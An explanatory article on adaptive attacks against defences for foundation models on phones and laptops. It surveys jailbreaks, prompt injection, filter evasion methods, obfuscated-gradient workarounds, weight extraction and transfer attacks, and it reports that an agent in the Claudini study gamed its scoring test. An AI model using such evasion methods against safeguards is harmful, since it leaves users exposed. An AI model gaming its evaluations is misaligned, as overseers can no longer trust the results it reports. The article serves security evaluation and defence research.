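# Adaptive attacks against defences for foundation models on constrained devices

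## What are adaptive attacks and constrained devices?

An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against a particular defence. A static attack is a fixed attack, or set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence. Both terms come from research on protecting machine-learning models from hostile inputs, and they now apply to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Foundation models increasingly run directly on phones, laptops and robots. These are constrained devices because their memory, computing power, energy or response time limits which model they can run and which defences can run alongside it.

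Suppose a phone has an assistant that summarises incoming messages. A stranger sends the phone's owner a message containing a hidden instruction to the assistant. The phone's maker foresaw such attacks and put a filter in front of the assistant. In the maker's tests, the filter caught nearly every hostile message in a published collection. But the collection was a year old, and the stranger, who owns the same model of phone, spent an evening trying wordings until one got past the filter. The maker's test accurately measured how well the filter caught the published messages, but it had almost no bearing on whether the filter would catch this one.

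RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes an attack on the language model built into Apple's operating systems. Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, combined two techniques. One made the model perform a task of the attacker's choosing, and the other got text past the filters that, as far as the researchers could tell, Apple places before and after the model. The attack succeeded 76% of the time in a test with 100 random prompts. RSAC reported it in October 2025, and Apple hardened its systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign that criminals had used the attack. Apple publishes few details of its filters, so outsiders cannot tell which attacks Apple had tested them against.

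### Attacks and defences

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts foundation models into language models, multimodal models that also take in images or sound, and image and video generators. Robots also use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. All of these models accept outside input, which an attacker can shape. The classic attack on image models is the adversarial example, an input altered so that the model misclassifies it.

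Research on attacks against language models mostly studies jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining something dangerous. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or the message above, and turns the model against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails as typical results of an injection. On a phone, a jailbreaker has physical access to the target, whereas an injector may never touch the victim's phone but can buy the same model of phone and practise on it.

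Developers use three families of defence. Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on adversarial inputs paired with the responses it should give, so that it learns to resist attacks. This does not make the model larger, so it suits small devices. Its effectiveness depends heavily on which attacks the developers included in training.

An input filter is a separate check, often a small guard model, that blocks suspect inputs before the main model acts on them. Developers can add or replace it without retraining anything else. However, it uses memory and time on every request, and it can miss attacks or flag harmless inputs. The share of harmless inputs it flags is its false-positive rate. A filter strict enough to stop every attack would probably block many harmless inputs too.

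Anomaly detectors flag inputs, internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its output) or behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. They need no examples of attacks, so they could in principle catch new ones. But they have no basis for flagging a hostile input that an attacker has made look normal.

The usual measure of failure for all three is the attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal or the share of target tasks on which at least one attempt does. An attacker who tries ten times on each of 100 tasks and succeeds once on each has a rate of 10% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

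### The order of play

The defender has to commit first. A phone maker trains the model, chooses a filter and ships both; the attacker then studies what has shipped and picks whatever works best against it. In symbols, the defender faces this problem:

$$\min_{d \in D} \; \max_{a \in A} \; S(d, a)$$

Here *d* is a defence and *D* is the set of defences that the maker could deploy, meaning those that fit on the device and leave the assistant useful. Similarly, *a* is an attack and *A* is the set of attacks allowed by the threat model, which defines what the attacker wants and knows, what they can change, and what resources they have. *S*(*d*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*. The inner maximum is the success rate of the best attack against a given defence, and the outer minimum selects the defence for which that rate is lowest. Because the maximum is inside the minimum,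 the attacker may choose *a* after seeing *d*.

A static test replaces *A* with a short list of attacks that the tester fixed in advance. Every attack on the list belongs to *A*, so the highest success rate on the list can't exceed the highest in *A*. A static test can therefore overestimate the defence's robustness but never underestimate it. Adaptive testing can also overestimate it if the tester searches badly. Nasr and colleagues note that an experiment can at most fail to show that a defence is broken. Only a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, and that proof doesn't cover attacks beyond the limit.

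Static tests can greatly overstate how well a defence works. Nasr and colleagues, a team largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

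The team followed each defence's own evaluation where it could, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. Some of the models were also far too big for a phone. But the gap between 1% and 95% comes from the testing method, and there is no obvious reason a smaller model would avoid it.

A constrained device can shrink *D*, the set of defences available to the maker. If a defence needs more memory than the phone has, the maker must remove it from *D*, and the minimum over a smaller set can only stay the same or get worse.

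### What the attacker knows

The attacks that are feasible depend on the attacker's access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, sees its internal states and can compute gradients, the numbers that show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at results. At one black-box level, these include the model's scores (the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs), and at the other they contain only the final text. The level of access can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. A research tool named REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models from real mobile apps back into a form that exposes gradients. White-box attacks on such models then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. These were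 small, specialised models, not foundation models.

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The assumption is practical because attackers can learn a design from leaks, published papers or the product itself, and a defender can change a key quickly but cannot recall a design from a hundred million phones. It also keeps tests from overstating the strength of a defence that works only against attackers who do not know its design.

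MELON, one of the 12 defences, gives a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. It looks for prompt injections by running the model twice, the second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction presumably came from the data, and MELON flags an injection. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this scheme, and 95% of the time with full information.

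Nasr and colleagues also do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Most people who send hostile messages to strangers will not rent a cluster, but one capable person can develop an attack and share it with others. The team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Kerckhoffs's assumption is close to literally true on a device, because the maker hands over the model and its defences with the hardware. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports the recovery of 155 models in Core ML, Apple's format for on-device machine learning: 73 of the 276 model packages on a test device and 82 of 579 from firmware. However, as far as RSAC could determine, users and apps cannot directly read the unencrypted weights of Apple's language model and must go through an interface that the operating system controls.

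### What constrains a device

Memory is the hardest limit. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, and a conventional language model needs all of them in working memory while it runs. Three billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up 6 GB. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduces this to 1.5 GB at 4 bits each and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. The device's memory must also hold the text in progress, the software that runs the model, the operating system and the owner's other apps.

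Real products are close to these figures. Apple (2025) describes an on-device model of about three billion weights that it trained to tolerate 2-bit storage. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*, the two smallest versions of Gemma 4, an openly released Google model, run on devices with 6 and 8 GB of memory. A three-billion-weight model at 16 bits would fill all 6 GB of the smaller device. Defences need memory too. A guard model with one billion weights adds half a gigabyte at 4 bits, which is negligible in a data centre but a third of what a three-billion-weight main model uses at the same precision. Quantization also rounds the weights, which can change how a model behaves.

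Defences also use energy and time. A defence such as MELON, which runs the model twice, roughly doubles the work for each request. On a phone, this drains the battery and keeps the user waiting. Small checks take much less work. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Apple's text-message classifiers took between 13.1 and 52 milliseconds. Whether even that delay is acceptable depends on the job, since a moving robot arm has less time to spare than a person reading a summary. Attackers can also target energy use. Sponge poisoning tampers with a model during training so that fewer of its internal activations are zero and the chip can skip less of the work. In one experiment, it raised battery consumption on mobile processors by 14 to 21% while the model's accuracy held steady.

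The remaining constraint is that the company cannot monitor attacks from a server. A company that runs its model in a data centre can notice an account that sends a thousand near-identical failed attacks, suspend it, and change the filter for everyone the same day. According to AppleInsider, Apple does not see what users type when it is processed on the device. This improves privacy but prevents Apple from monitoring for attacks in this way. The operating system can still enforce rules locally, but a fix has to reach each phone as an update, and users who had not installed version 26.4 remained vulnerable to RSAC's attack.

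### Which models run on devices in late 2026

In June 2026 Apple presented two on-device models, AFM 3 Core, with three billion weights, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion. The larger model would need 10 GB at 4 bits per weight, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts that suit a given request, between one and four billion weights at a time. Apple reserves this model for its most capable chips. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing the Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models* that the new models belong to iOS 27 and macOS 27, which puts them on laptops as well as phones. Apple says that it uses guardrail models for each language and has people try to break the system, but its announcement gives no attack success rates.

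Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano, which the Android Developers Blog (2026) reported was on more than 140 million devices in April. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, name the two small Gemma 4 models as the foundation of the next version, Gemini Nano 4. Boone and Rathi (2026), in *The Pixel 11 series*, describe the model on the Pixel 11 phones, on sale since August, as the latest Gemini Nano model. Android Authority found only seven phones on Google's list for Nano 4, four of them Pixels and three Samsung foldables. Anyone may download Gemma 4, which gives an attacker white-box access to a close relative of the phone's model. The resulting attack's success on the phone would depend on transfer, the extent to which an attack or a defence made for one model or setting works on another.

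Transfer is also a problem for defenders, because a filter that works on one build may not work on another. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* tells app developers that different versions of Gemini Nano run on different devices. Each specific version, defined by its weights, number format and runtime software, is a separate build. If a maker tests its filter on one build but ships it with five, it has no test results for the other four.

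### What research on devices has covered

Research on attacks against on-device models and research on defences for them concentrate on different threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 71 works on the security of models that run on mobile and other small hardware. Sixty-one are primary studies, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences, and the rest appear to be earlier surveys. Adversarial attacks, which feed the model crafted inputs to make it answer wrongly, are the largest attack category, with six of the 17 papers, but the reviewers found no defence paper that addresses them. Instead, 27 of the 44 defence papers protect intellectual property by stopping people from copying the model, a threat that only four attack papers study.

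The threat is not confined to laboratories. One of the six attack papers tested 1,250 commercial apps and found potential weaknesses in 47%.

The figure of zero is slightly misleading. The review's text describes one system, FakeNN, as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but its tables list it under theft alone. The search was also narrow. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched only Scopus, for peer-reviewed papers published between January 2019 and December 2025 with a phrase such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML" (machine learning on microcontrollers) in the title, abstract or keywords. A general paper on adversarial training would rarely use those words, even if its method worked well on a phone. In an earlier survey of TinyML, which the review summarises, Huckelberry and colleagues consider adversarial training light enough for microcontrollers but rule out several heavier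 protections as computationally infeasible.

So usable defences may well exist, but the review found no published work that builds one for a small device and measures it there. Work on foundation models is especially scarce. Only five of the 44 defence papers concern language models, and they deal mainly with theft and leaks.

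## How does an attacker adapt to a defence?

An attacker tries to defeat a defence in much the same way whether it protects a phone or a data centre. They try an input, look at the system's response, and use it to choose the next input. The stranger who spent an evening trying wordings on their own phone was doing this by hand. Researchers who test defences mostly use software, which can make hundreds of attempts.

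### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues break the process into four steps that repeat in a loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by how close it came to the goal, selects the best, and updates the way new candidates are produced.

The score has to come from the whole defended system. Suppose the attacker tests wordings on a copy of the phone's language model without its filter. The loop will find messages that work on the model, but the filter may block every one. If the attacker instead sends each candidate through the filter and the model together, a blocked message gets a low score and the loop moves on to other wordings. An attacker can therefore turn a static attack into an adaptive one just by changing what the loop measures.

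*IterInject* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. It tested attacks on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent with several layers of protection. A plain malicious instruction succeeded on one of nine targets, and an instruction that a language model had disguised in a single attempt also succeeded on one. When the language model could revise the disguise after seeing the result, the attack succeeded on five. Nine targets is a small sample, and the attack never fully achieved the most serious goals, which involved lasting changes to files.

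The loop also needs a score that shows how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. If the only feedback is success or failure, almost every early candidate scores zero and the attacker is guessing at random. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the target's response and score each attempt from 1 to 10. However, an automated attacker can raise such a score without getting any closer to success. During the team's attack on a defence named StruQ, the software started repeating the target phrase. The score rose because language models tend to echo repeated text, but this revealed nothing about StruQ. For this reason, the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

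### How the defence enters the objective

Let *G*(*x*) measure how close the model comes to doing what the attacker wants when it receives input *x*. Against an undefended model, the attacker simply looks for the *x* that makes *G*(*x*) as large as possible. Now add a filter that gives each input a suspicion score *F*(*x*) and blocks anything above a threshold *τ*. The attacker's problem becomes:

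$$\max_{x} \; G(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x) \le \tau$$

It is often easier to search for a single number, so attackers combine the two parts:

$$J(x) = G(x) - \lambda F(x)$$

Here *λ* sets how heavily the attacker penalises suspicion. For example, an attacker might choose between two candidate messages, the first with *G* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.8 and the second with *G* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.1. An attacker who ignores the filter keeps the first, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. With *λ* = 1, the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.5, so an adaptive attacker keeps the second, which gets through.

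The attacker does not need to see the filter's internal numbers to do this. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes an attack on agents that keep notes about their past work. A language model wrote false notes claiming that the agent had already completed a safety check, while a filter called SENTINEL looked for suspicious wording. After each failed attempt, the researchers told the attacking model whether SENTINEL had caught the note or the note had failed to convince the agent. These two messages correspond to *F* and *G*, so the attacker can use them to decide which half of the problem to work on. In a separate test with hand-written notes designed to evade SENTINEL, the attack succeeded in 133 of 300 trials both with and without the filter. The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough for many laptops.

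Adversarial training changes the model, and therefore *G*, but adds no *F* to the objective, so the attacker runs the original loop on the new model.

### Four kinds of attacker

A gradient attacker needs white-box access to compute gradients, which show how to change the input to help the attack most. This works well on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the attacker has to turn each calculated direction into a choice between whole tokens. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a text of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable, and they used GCG against only one of the 12 defences they tested.

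In a reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes candidate attacks, and training gradually adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The model had five rounds to improve a candidate in each session, and the team ran 32 sessions per sample. This kind of attacker needs no gradients from the target, but the team's scoring relied on the probabilities that the target assigned to the desired text, which many products don't reveal. The attacker also needs enough hardware to train a language model.

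A search attack needs no training. Software keeps a pool of earlier attempts and uses a language model to rewrite the promising ones. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this, generating eight candidates at a time and allowing up to 800 queries to the target, although progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Search can work from the target's visible responses alone, but against filters the team also gave the attacker the detector's confidence score. Search is probably the most practical automated method for someone who has the phone and access to a large language model.

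Human attackers need the least access and almost no computing power, but they need skill and time. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios also used to test the search attack, whereas the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because it sets many of them against a single run of the software. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

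### Obfuscated gradients

Some defences stop gradient attacks by making the gradient useless. The model still has the weakness, but the attacker can no longer find it with the usual method. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect and showed how to get around it.

A model with a single input is enough to show how it happens. Let *x* be the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1. The defence first rounds *x* to the nearest tenth, written *r*(*x*), and the model then computes a score:

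$$s(x) = 2.8 - 5\,r(x)$$

The model labels the pixel "dark" if *s* is positive and "bright" if it is negative. The original pixel has *x* = 0.52, which rounds to 0.5 and gives *s* = 0.3, so the label is "dark". The attacker wants the label "bright" and may change the brightness by at most 0.05.

The rounded value is 0.5 for every *x* between 0.45 and 0.55, so a small change in *x* has no effect on *s* and the gradient is exactly zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore stays at 0.52 and doesn't find an input that flips the label. But such an input exists: *x* = 0.56 rounds to 0.6 and gives *s* = −0.2, which flips the label with a change of only 0.04. A tester who tried only the gradient attack would wrongly report that the defence had worked.

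To find that input, the attacker keeps the rounding to calculate the score but treats *r*(*x*) as equal to *x* to calculate the gradient. The gradient is then −5, so increasing *x* should lower the score. With steps of 0.02, the attacker moves to 0.54, which changes nothing, and then to 0.56, where the label flips. Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It works when the substitute behaves roughly like the step it replaces, but it may take more iterations because each calculated direction is slightly wrong.

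In this example, the rounding makes the model easier to attack. Any *x* above 0.55 works, which is a fifth of the permitted range, so an attacker guessing at random would need about five tries. Without the rounding, *x* would have to exceed 0.56, and only a tenth of the range would work.

Rounding is one of several ways to break a gradient. A defence may also apply a random change to each input, such as resizing an image by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw is then a poor guide to the next. Evaluators deal with this by averaging the gradient over many draws:

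$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here *f* is the model, *t* is a random transformation and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are separate draws. The attacker doesn't need to predict which transformation the defence will pick, because the resulting input works against most of them. Finally, a defence that passes its input through a long chain of calculations can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can often bypass the chain by substituting a simpler calculation or rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

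The published defences that Athalye and colleagues studied failed in these ways. One group defended an image classifier with random resizing and padding, and dismissed a stronger attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own best attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, but an attack that averaged over the random choices reduced it to zero. Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a series of binary digits. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which the new attack reduced to 30%. The adversarially trained model it was meant to improve on kept 47%, so adding the encoding weakened the defence.

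Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. Random guessing may find adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses, as in the pixel example, or black-box attacks may outperform white-box ones. Another sign is an attack that fails even when it can change the input without limit, since replacing the whole image ought to fool any classifier. These checks are particularly useful on small devices because quantized models round numbers, which can make a gradient attack fail even if nobody intended the rounding as a defence.

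### Early results on image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without a proof, to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two, which both used adversarial training, were as robust as claimed.

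Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks they described as adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

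The original tests had often failed because researchers took an attack adapted to an earlier defence and ran it on their own without changing it. Other researchers optimised a quantity that didn't reliably track success, so even a perfect search might have ended at an input that didn't beat the defence. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

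### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers then forgot much of this. They think defence testing in 2025 was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier, because researchers went back to fixed collections of known attacks. The 12 defences they attack include prompting defences, adversarially trained models, filters and two that rely on secret information.

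The team tested the defences against jailbreaks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For most of the prompt-injection defences, it used 80 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools such as email and a calendar. The table gives attack success rates. A range shows the lowest and highest results across four underlying models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign 70B. The range for RPO instead covers two attacks on HarmBench, a gradient attack (96%) and a reinforcement-learning attack (98%). The team measured the static rates itself with AgentDojo's standard attack, except where the table says "originally reported". A dash means the team did not measure a static rate for that defence.

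| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for comparison | – | 0–35% | 75–100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% originally reported, 5% in the retest | 96% |
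| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 0–35% | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 0–33% | 56–90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret information | Almost no attacks missed, as originally reported | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Secret information | 0–23% | 71–95% |

Wherever a static range starts at zero, GPT-5 Mini is one of the models at zero. The standard attack never succeeded on that model, with or without any of the team's defences, so a developer who ran only the static test would have seen a perfect score and learned nothing about the defence. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of the samples with no defence in place.

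The results on GPT-5 Mini complicate Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defences add no robustness. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching failed at least 95% of the time on the other three models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would raise the success rates on this model, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

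Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on something that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a separate detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, the data must have distracted it, and the system flags the data. To defeat this defence, Nasr and colleagues scored each candidate input on whether the main model did the attacker's task and whether the detector still repeated the key, giving the second criterion 1.5 times the weight of the first. The reinforcement-learning attacker did poorly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them. The successful inputs redefined the model's task rather than telling the model to abandon it, so that a model asked to judge the sentiment of a text classified it as spam or normal, and the detector did not flag the input.

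MELON compares the model's actions on the user's real request with its actions on a dummy request. Once the attacking software had a description of this scheme, it soon found injections that took effect only during the real request, so the dummy run looked clean. Even without the description, it often found such injections by luck.

MELON's results were different in the human contest. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker would need nearly 30 times as many attempts. MELON seems to have slowed participants down considerably on some models, though they still produced 69 successful injections against it across the models. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% of submissions to 43.7%. Each of these comparisons uses a single pair of tasks, and the participants varied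 widely in skill, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

### What the twelve results leave out

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a phone maker cannot learn from their results whether a filter would make an attack cost ten dollars or ten thousand. The one indirect clue comes from AgentDojo, where the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, excluding cases where the search failed. If a phone took five seconds to answer each query, 110 queries would take about nine minutes.

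The 12 defences are not a representative sample of what a developer could use. The team left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's steps before it reads any untrusted data, because the attack would certainly have failed in most of the selected scenarios. The table also does not rank the 12 against each other.

Most evaluations of agent security still use a fixed attack, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences meant to stop people from retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. They found that researchers had tested these defences largely against fixed attacks too, which left the claims of robustness incomplete.

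### Automating the adaptive attacker

Static tests persist partly because adaptive ones take expert labour. If Tramèr and colleagues were right that nobody can automate adaptive tests, every new defence needs a skilled person to attack it. AI agents that write and run code have since made that claim less certain.

The first attempts to have agents write attacks had limited success. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code of image-classifier defences and asked them to produce working attacks. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21%. Messy research code caused much of the difficulty. These figures are from early 2025, and the models are now several generations old.

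Coding assistants soon proved useful against defences for language models. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a rule-based defence called DRIFT, identified the hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Such attacks threaten any defence that relies on a secret in its own code.

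*Claudini* (2026) used agents to improve the attack algorithm itself. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 published gradient attacks and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote a new variant, tested it, read the result and tried again, about 100 times in a run. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that filters unsafe messages. On 40 test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method got past the filter 47.5% of the time, and the best new one 80%. Against the 70-billion-weight MetaSecAlign, the best new algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning. Against the 8-billion-weight version, which is closer to what a laptop can run, the best new algorithm succeeded 92% of the time.

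The agents had never seen MetaSecAlign when they developed the algorithms that beat it. They developed them on three unrelated models with about seven billion weights each. They built a better general-purpose optimiser, which then used MetaSecAlign's gradients to search for inputs. They did not study the defence and work out how it might fail, which Tramèr and colleagues said required a person. *Claudini* also found that the agents mostly recombined published ideas and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. In one run, once the agent stopped finding legitimate improvements, it began gaming the test by lengthening the attack text beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. All the new algorithms need white-box access.

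Other systems automate the black-box loop. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks, and the system keeps or reverses each edit according to its score. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new prompt injections for each combination of agent and defence. In one test with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero. AutoDojo's injections raised it substantially against all of them except Progent, which checks the agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text.

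An automated attacker can also be too weak for the system it is testing. *APEX* (2026), which presents a newer defence for agents, tried AutoDojo on AgentDojo tasks with a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The generated attacks did little better than the original static ones. The paper left this result out of its adaptive tests, rather than presenting it as evidence of robustness, because the attack had put so little pressure on the system.

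## What does an attacker gain from owning one of the devices?

Each of these attack methods needs gradients, scores or at least the text of the reply from its target. A company that runs its model in a data centre decides which of these to send back. Someone who buys a phone with the model on it has a copy of it, and with enough effort may get all of them.

### Weights, queries and updates

Makers can encrypt the model file, but the phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to copy them from memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected and the others encrypted only the files. Extracted weights give the attacker white-box access and let them run the model many times on a computer faster than the phone.

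An owner who controls the operating system may also be able to switch off an input filter that runs as a separate program. That can be enough for a jailbreak, because the jailbreaker only needs the model on their own phone to answer. It doesn't help with a prompt injection, because the hostile message still has to get past the filter on the victim's phone. For prompt injection, the attacker mainly gains the ability to test messages unobserved on their own phone and send the victim only the one that worked.

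The operating system could count failed attempts and slow down anyone who makes too many, but an attacker can avoid that limit by running a copy of the model on another computer. When the maker ships a fix, the attacker can update one phone, leave another on the old version, and compare the two to see what changed.

### How far 300 tries go

Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of working each time and every try is independent of the others. The chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

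$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, the chance that every try fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of at least one success. At five seconds per query, 300 tries take 25 minutes. Someone could therefore break a phone that quickly even if its maker tested each attack once and reported a success rate of 1%.

Real tries are not independent. If the phone always picks the model's most probable next token, sending the same text 300 times gives the same reply each time, so it counts as one try. An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on later tries than on the first. The 1% is also usually an average over requests that differ greatly in difficulty. If ten of 100 harmful requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other 90 never succeed, the average is 1%. After 300 tries at each request, the attacker will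 almost certainly have succeeded on all ten and none of the others, which is a success rate of 10%, far below the 95% from the formula.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three automated jailbreak methods on 159 harmful requests, with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini as targets. After 1,000 tries per request, between 72% and 100% of the requests had succeeded at least once, depending on the method, the model and the automated judge that decided whether a reply was harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller and more like a model that would run on a phone, the share was at least 88%.

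To predict such results from shorter tests, the team gives each request its own success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests broken at least once is then:

$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

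The fraction does not depend on *N* (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole). The share of unbroken requests therefore shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −*α*. It shrinks much more slowly than in the simple formula because the remaining requests are increasingly the hard ones. With *α* = 0.4, a value the team used in a simulation, ten times as many tries leave about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries, about 12% remain unbroken after 1,000.

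Short tests can also underestimate an attacker's success. A tester who sees a request fail 100 times might record its probability of success as zero and predict that it will never succeed. For an attack that makes small random changes to a request's text, this method predicted a 77% success rate on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 tries. The actual rate was 93%, and the new formula predicted 89%. The same attack was less successful than a rival on the first try but overtook it by the 15th, so a tester who allows one try per request may misjudge which attack is the greater threat.

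In three of their settings, Feng and colleagues needed 223, 320 and 484 tries to break 95% of the requests. These figures are close to the 300 above only by coincidence, because the 300 came from an assumed success rate of 1%. At five seconds each, 484 tries would take 40 minutes per request. A separate filter in front of the model would presumably raise the count, but the team did not test one.

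### Attacks from a related model

An attacker who can't extract the model's weights from the phone can develop the attack on a surrogate, a similar model that they have. Models tend to fail on some of the same inputs if they share training data or have similar architectures. The most similar surrogates also share weights with the phone's model, because many companies fine-tune an openly released model, which means training it further for their own purpose.

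In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well jailbreaks carry over between such relatives. They fine-tuned each of eight released chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics. The attacker had the released model but could not query the fine-tuned versions. Prompts produced by running GCG on the released models also worked on the fine-tuned versions for 9.4% to 39.6% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the model family. The team's own method, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), raised this to between 62.6% and 89.0%.

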